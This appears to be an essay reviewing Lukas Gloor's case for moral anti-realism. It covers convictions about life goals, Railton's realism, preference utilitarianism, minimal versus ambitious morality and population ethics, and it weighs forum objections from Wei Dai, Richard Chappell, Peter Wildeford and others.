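Some people feel that their actions would matter much less if morality were under-defined. They might therefore act as though naturalist moral realism were true, even if they doubted it. They would keep an open mind for as long as possible so that they could recognize the true morality if they found it.

Gloor explains whom this should persuade with an analogy to a landscape in which every clearly visible mountain is a complete and coherent moral view. A person who sees only fog should be uncertain about moral realism. If the fog clears and they see one unmistakable mountain, they are justified in believing realism. If they see several, they are justified in rejecting it, and it makes no sense to ask which mountain is correct.

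Two people may both want to act morally and both see several mountains, or moral views they could adopt. One can't choose because every choice feels arbitrary. The wager works for this person, who loses nothing by reflecting further and might discover that they had misread the landscape. The other has already built their life around one of these views, and would have to give it up to become fully open-minded again.

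In Gloor's view, that loss would be just as bad as missing the true morality. Both people care about features of a moral view that seem to them to capture what doing good is. If all sophisticated reasoners felt the same way about the same features, realism would be true, but their agreement would not change what either person cares about. Realism therefore gets no priority over an existing conviction.

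The possibility that moral realism is true still counts in proportion to how likely it is. Gloor says that even a low credence in realism gives people a weak reason to reflect more, and that moral views that look separate may turn out to be parts of a single view. A person with convictions can therefore ignore the wager on realism, but can't ignore the possibility that they are wrong about how these views relate.

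### Whether commitment needs moral truth

An imagined critic in the ninth post asks why anti-realists would bother to form detailed moral views when they know that other reasonable people will never share them. Gloor first answers that many anti-realists do form such views. When a reader of the framework post stressed that effective altruism needs a strong core, Gloor agreed, but listed committed anti-realists who had helped to build the movement, including Peter Singer when he wrote *Practical Ethics*. These examples show that people can be dedicated without believing in moral truth, but not that such dedication makes sense, which was the critic's question.

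Gloor's better answer is that someone moved by Singer's drowning child is motivated by concern for the child, and would still care if philosophers disagreed about population ethics. Disagreement would matter if it were evidence that they had made a mistake, but under anti-realism it often isn't. This argument is good for caring about others but weaker for contested details, because people who care about the child can still wonder why they favour one theory of well-being over another. Gloor replies that once people see the options clearly, they either find they have a strong opinion or they don't.

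In July 2025 Gloor commented on a forum post that urged people to be less certain about such questions. He suggested asking how far ethics resembles science and how far it resembles choosing a career, which depends on personal interests but also has parts that people can research. The post's author replied that the career analogy puts too much weight on what a person happens to like. The author also said that Gloor should not call anti-realism obviously true, because neither of them had the kind of evidence that settles disputes in science. Gloor agreed that they lacked such evidence but thought this supported his view, because he takes realism to be the claim that ethics is more like the natural sciences. This inference is too quick, because we would also expect to lack decisive evidence if ethics had answers that were very hard to find.

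Wei Dai, who has written for years about the philosophical problems that AI raises, made a stronger version of the challenge that autumn in the comments on the LessWrong post *Reminder* (2025), which calls morality an unsolved problem (Gloor prefers "under-defined"). Dai asked why anyone should settle their basic assumptions now, when future tools might show them what they would conclude from each set of assumptions after a hundred years of thought. He argued that nobody would advise a person living a thousand years ago to lock in their views, and asked why we shouldn't wait another thousand years ourselves.

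Gloor replied that waiting has drawbacks. He doubts that he would have worked as hard or had as many ideas if he had not known that he was working to reduce suffering. He also thinks that a much more intelligent version of himself might see more considerations and be just as disoriented, and that refusing to commit to any way of reasoning is not a neutral option. He said that some questions already seem clear to him, and that forming a conviction can feel more like discovering who one is than making a careful choice.

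Dai's historical example is still a good objection, because many people a thousand years ago would also have said their moral views were clear to them. Gloor's replies are most convincing for choices that nobody can postpone. In an earlier exchange under the ninth post, he called the choice between living for oneself and living for others the most straightforward case for deciding early, because people have to live one way or another in the meantime. He thinks some people can also settle their broad views on population ethics, since no new argument is likely to get all sophisticated reasoners to agree. But a person's own view could change even if everyone else's stayed the same. Gloor uses "conviction" to mean only that someone is very confident they won't change their mind, and he accepts that they occasionally will. He prefers to wait before settling his views on consciousness, which he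 still finds confusing and not too urgent.

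## What becomes of altruism, moral theory and other people's goals

Even if different life goals can be defensible, people who want to help others might all have the same goal. Gloor thinks the best argument for this comes from Peter Railton's 1986 paper *Moral Realism*, which suggests how "doing good impartially" could have one correct meaning.

### Railton's proposal

In Gloor's summary, Railton concedes that what is good for a person is subjective and up to that person. For Railton, acting morally then means impartially weighing everything that is good for each individual, as that individual sees it. Even if people disagreed completely about how to live, there would still be a fact about which of two policies was morally better.

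Gloor objects that the total good can't be better defined than its parts. The choice between extreme longevity and an ordinary lifespan already suggested that a person's own good is under-defined. Gloor adds the choice of whether to enter an experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people pleasant but unreal experiences. He also considers the choice of whether to care only about one's own happiness. For people who do, relationships become placeholders until something better comes along, which some people can accept and others can't. He concludes that there is no single correct way to make the world good for everyone, because people value different kinds of lives.

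Put that way, the objection doesn't work against Railton, who can allow for any amount of variety among people. It works better when applied to one person. If the same person could end up making either choice about longevity, it is unclear what an impartial observer should count as good for them.

### Preference utilitarianism

Railton could reply that morality only requires that people get what they value, whatever that is. This leads to preference utilitarianism, which judges actions by how well they satisfy everyone's preferences. Gloor considers it highly useful and arguably underrated. He calls it the obvious way to be altruistic toward a fixed group of people with fixed preferences. But he gives three reasons to doubt that it is the one correct account of doing good.

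People have conflicting motives, so what counts as a preference is often unclear. Someone without a life goal mostly follows short-term needs, and Gloor sees no clear way to extract long-term preferences from those. A preference utilitarian also has to decide whether life goals count for more than life plans, and what preferences animals have. Ideal reasoners might agree on the answers, but Gloor sees no particular reason to expect them to.

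Preference utilitarianism also leaves population ethics open, because giving equal weight to everyone's interests doesn't determine how many people to create or what they should want. For example, it doesn't settle whether we may create minds that would prefer constant misery to never having been born. Peter Singer, when he was a preference utilitarian, described a view on which creating happy people is neutral. He acknowledged that it led to paradoxes but had nothing better to propose. Others have suggested judging populations by an average, or giving full weight to people who might never exist. Gloor notes that there is no consensus and doubts that there is a right answer.

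Gloor also argues that satisfying people's preferences can differ from benefiting them. A preference utilitarian would, at least at first, care as much about helping a self-absorbed person become emperor of their own planet as about helping an activist reduce animal suffering. Success might not even make the activist happier, since she may value her impact more than her own well-being. Gloor wants a moral view to tell him how to benefit others, so preference utilitarianism doesn't satisfy him. He sees it more as a proposal for cooperation among people with different goals, similar in that respect to contractualism, which bases morality on terms people could agree to. He accepts that treating preference utilitarianism as altruism is defensible, but thinks there is another defensible account.

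MichaelStJules replied in February 2022 that helping an effective altruist succeed helps that person flourish, especially if their goal is to be a good person, but agreed that it would be odd to say this of someone who never learned of the success or had no part in it. Gloor answered with the case of Alice, who believes she is the best candidate for a role that serves her life goal. You are confident that she isn't, so you vote against her, and she becomes depressed. You have advanced her goal, and one could say that you did something good for her, since there is value in living without illusions. Gloor thinks this description is defensible but not the only natural one. His argument only requires that people can reasonably distinguish helping Alice from helping her cause.

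MichaelStJules also asked whether torture and depression could be bad even when they don't frustrate a life goal. Gloor agreed, saying that reducing suffering is unambiguously part of altruism and that we should care about a person who just plays video games all day, as we should about animals. He does not use life goals as the basic units of a moral theory, but he says that if someone has a life goal, it is "clearly relevant somehow". The concession makes the framework more plausible but also less unified, because life goals no longer explain everything an altruist has reason to care about.

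### Two questions in place of one

Moral philosophers often ask which moral theory is correct. Gloor thinks the everyday word "morality" covers several subjects, and that people can look for answers once they say which one they mean. He highlights two. One is what a person's own life goals are, including whether to live for oneself or for others. He compares this to existentialism and to asking why one wants to get up in the morning. The other is how to treat people whose life goals are different.

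Under this division, some moral theories that are usually seen as rivals can be compatible. Someone might adopt classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness, as a life goal. Kantian ethics, contractualism and preference utilitarianism can be read as proposals for how people with different goals should get along. A person could therefore devote their life to increasing happiness and still keep promises to people with other aims. Many Kantians would reject this reading because they think their theory's requirements apply to everyone, whatever their goals. Gloor does not claim that his two subjects cover everything of interest in moral discourse.

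The framework is also meant to meet Gloor's three standards of relevance, clarity and completeness. Life goals are relevant, he writes, because they matter to us by definition. But having a life goal is optional, so this doesn't establish the framework's relevance to people who have only life plans. The framework is reasonably clear, apart from the unfinished account of trajectory-based goals. Gloor claims completeness for questions about what to do or value, not about how people use moral words. So an argument from ordinary language, such as the observation by Bentham's Bulldog that "is abortion wrong?" makes sense as a question, does not show that the framework is incomplete.

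### Whether some goals are more warranted than others

The philosopher Richard Y. Chappell posed a harder test for Gloor's framework in the forum debate that Bentham's Bulldog opened on 24 June 2025. Chappell commented the same day that some goals, such as promoting happiness and averting misery, are intrinsically more rationally warranted than their opposites. Chappell compared goals to beliefs, arguing that some things are good and worth desiring just as some things are true and worth believing. Within Gloor's framework, one can say that happiness appeals to nearly everyone as an aim, but Chappell makes the further claim that happiness is worth desiring.

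Peter Wildeford asked what standard Chappell was using. He argued that norms for beliefs have a purpose, which is to represent reality accurately, and that their existence doesn't prove there is one true morality, just as the rules of chess don't prove there is one true game. Wildeford's view of values was close to Gloor's. He accepted that there are objective facts about which actions best serve a given set of values, but he didn't see how anyone could establish which values to have without appealing to further values.

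Chappell replied that aiming at the truth doesn't settle what it is reasonable to believe. Every emerald found so far fits both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that those found before 2030 are green and the rest are blue. Chappell argued that someone in 2025 ought to expect green emeralds, even if the later ones turned out to be blue, and that a desire for true beliefs doesn't explain why that expectation is more reasonable. Wildeford called this a highly effective reply and accepted that "reasonable" is also relative to a goal, though one so widely shared that it seems to bind everyone.

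Chappell also argued that Wildeford's approach makes important questions trivial. Someone who knows all the implications of liberalism and Nazism can still wonder which is better justified, but on Wildeford's approach, the answer follows by logic once they fully specify a standard. Wildeford said that working out which view best fits what a person would endorse on reflection can still be hard, but he denied that there was any further question and asked what "really warranted" could mean.

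Gloor could translate Chappell's question into one about whether well-informed reasoners would all prefer the same goal. Chappell would reject the translation, because he thinks people can disagree about which standards are warranted even if neither side could ever persuade the other. The translation leaves out irreducible normativity, so Gloor's claim to completeness depends on his earlier argument that irreducible normativity has no clear meaning. The emerald example makes that argument harder to defend, because an anti-realist who finds talk of warranted goals empty has to explain why talk of reasonable beliefs is not, or give up both. But Chappell's clearest example contrasts happiness with misery, and it doesn't show how warrant would decide between contested goals.

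Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of a person who wants to eat a car, despite knowing that it will hurt and they won't enjoy it. An anti-realist has to say that this person is making no mistake in reasoning. Gloor's doubts about ill-inspired life goals don't help much here, because the person is fully informed. To criticize the goal, Gloor would have to appeal to flourishing, which may be a separate moral standard. Such goals are rare, but the framework is supposed to handle any meaningful question about what to value.

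Gloor lists Carlsmith among the people with anti-realist sympathies. In the essay *Seeing More Whole*, Carlsmith says that anti-realists find it harder than realists do to make sense of "getting it right". Someone who shrugs at a concentration camp seems blind or cowardly, and it sounds feeble to say only that they have different values. But Carlsmith doubts that adding objective moral facts would be enough to solve the problem. He expects that anti-realists can often give some account of getting it right, but the essay focuses on understanding oneself and choosing what to be.

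That approach does identify some errors. People can believe they have a consistent set of preferences when no such set is possible. They can also be wrong about who they are, like a man who writes that all men are created equal while he owns slaves. Carlsmith gives a harder case. A person eating pork chops is horrified to hear about a dog kept in a cramped crate, then remembers that farmers treat pigs in much the same way and feels nothing. Looking for a pattern in their reactions may show them that they care about soft fur, which might embarrass them. But if they examine all this and remain unmoved, Gloor's framework can't show that they have overlooked anything.

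### Whether the framework can be refuted

Gloor expects other critics to say he has missed a consideration that favours particular life goals. He would usually thank them and add it to the list. If people find the consideration appealing, they will act on it, and anyone giving advice about moral reasoning should mention it. This fits his view, taken from Wittgenstein, that moral philosophy describes the options and the questions worth asking.

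This is a useful way to organize moral arguments, because someone who has read Singer on poverty or Parfit on future people can use what they learned without first settling metaethics. But the translation changes the realist's claim from "you ought to care about this" to "you may find that you care about this", and realists hold that the first can be true when the second is false. If Gloor always translates arguments for particular goals in this way, no such argument could count against the framework.

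In *Moral Anti-Realism*, the overview of the sequence, Gloor observes that people patch the shortcomings of their frameworks and have trouble seeing blind spots from the inside. He therefore recommends trying out the other side's whole way of thinking instead of arguing over a single point. That is good advice for understanding an opponent, but it doesn't tell people which framework to keep afterwards. Gloor's own framework can be refuted mainly by challenging its premises. Evidence that ideal reasoners would converge would count against it, as would a good account of what irreducible reasons are.

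### Other people's goals

Gloor argues that, for anti-realists, having a moral life goal doesn't in itself justify overriding everyone else's goals. A confident realist might believe that the true morality justifies doing so, but an anti-realist's moral goal isn't meant to apply to everyone. Deciding what to live for is separate from deciding whether to thwart other people. Gloor compares this to democratic politics, where being a Democrat doesn't commit anyone to poisoning the tea of Republican voters. People can care a great deal about their preferred policies and still respect the political process.

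Gloor goes further and says that thwarting others' life goals is anti-social precisely because anti-realism is true. If anti-realism is true, people who override others can't claim to be enforcing a truth that applies to everybody. But anti-realism doesn't oblige them to cooperate, even if nothing about their life goals entitles them to override others. Realists can also have strong reasons for restraint, and many of them believe in rights.

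In October 2025 a commenter called TAG objected that many goals exclude one another. Two people can both become doctors, but they can't both be president, and every vote for the Democrats is an attempt to stop Republicans from getting the government they want. TAG added that nobody can claim to have solved morality without saying what to do when goals conflict. Gloor replied that if he claimed to have solved anything, it would be metaethics. He opposes thwarting others by going outside political and social norms, and he thinks hearing that this is disrespectful and uncooperative will be enough to motivate many people. In his view, no argument may work on those with Machiavellian tendencies, and everyone else should band together to keep them from gaining too much influence.

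The reply improves on the original principle because it permits elections and competition for jobs. But it also makes whether an act is anti-social depend largely on a society's norms. In a society whose laws protect slavery, an abolitionist who hides runaways thwarts slaveholders by breaking the norms, and few people would call that anti-social. Gloor therefore needs a way to tell which norms deserve respect.

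### Minimal and ambitious morality

Gloor develops the point in *Population Ethics Without Axiology*. An axiology is a theory of what is valuable in itself, and he denies that any is objectively correct. He follows the philosopher Johann Frick in thinking that things are good because of their relation to someone's interests or goals. "Interests" here includes needs that are essential to a person's flourishing even if the person doesn't rationally endorse them, so the post covers more than life goals.

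Minimal morality applies to everyone. Gloor summarizes it as "don't be a jerk", which means respecting that other people's interests and goals may differ from one's own. Ambitious morality is for people who want to dedicate themselves to doing the most altruistic thing. It is under-defined wherever interests and goals aren't fixed, especially when we decide whom to create.

The choice whether to have children shows how minimal and ambitious morality fit together. People can choose their own goals, so they are free to have no children or to want as many as possible. Minimal morality requires that any children they have can expect to be happy and that the parents take good care of them. Gloor imagines Joanne, who argues against having children, and Marianne, who argues for creating as many happy people as possible. They have different ambitious moralities, and each may try to persuade others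 as long as she stays within the bounds of civil society.

Gloor explains what we owe people who don't yet exist by imagining a court in which they address their potential creators. They can make complaints that nobody who cares about fairness could ignore, such as that they regret having been born. They can also appeal to people who already want to help them, but their appeals conflict. One possible person would accept the risk of a bad life for the chance of a good one, while another would rather not exist than take that risk. People who decide against having children wrong nobody in particular, but if they knowingly create a miserable child, that child has a complaint against them.

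Gloor argues that minimal morality has its own authority and is not just an easy version of ambitious morality. If it were just an easy version, Joanne and Marianne would each have a different one, and neither version would be fair to the other person. In a comment, he says that someone who thought preventing suffering was the one correct morality might think it acceptable to destroy the world. An anti-realist with the same concern can treat that concern as a vote for the future they want, and would not act on it unilaterally.

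One commenter asked why minimal morality shouldn't require people to make the world vastly better when they can do so with little sacrifice. Gloor agreed that it sometimes should, and said in another reply that it covers Singer's drowning child case. He also thinks minimal morality appeals mainly because it is uncontroversial. These claims are in tension, since many people reject the duties to distant strangers that Singer draws from the example.

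Gloor acknowledges that the scope of minimal morality is fuzzy and that its justification could be clearer. He also has no precise account of what it is about interests and goals that makes things valuable, and no satisfying answer to the non-identity problem. In one example of that problem, a couple can conceive a child now, or wait a few days and have a different child who would be healthier and better off. Waiting seems right, but if they don't wait, the child they have can hardly complain, because that child would otherwise never have existed.

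Gloor suggests treating the possible children as an interest group whose members don't know which of them will be born. They would agree that the couple should wait. A commenter objected that groups have no interests beyond those of their members, and that comparing groups seems to bring back the kind of value theory Gloor tries to avoid in the post. Gloor acknowledged some tension, and said that minimal morality forbids only what is worse on basically all defensible views about creating people. But some of the views he considers defensible focus on people who exist or are sure to exist, and on the simplest of these, having the first child isn't worse for anyone.
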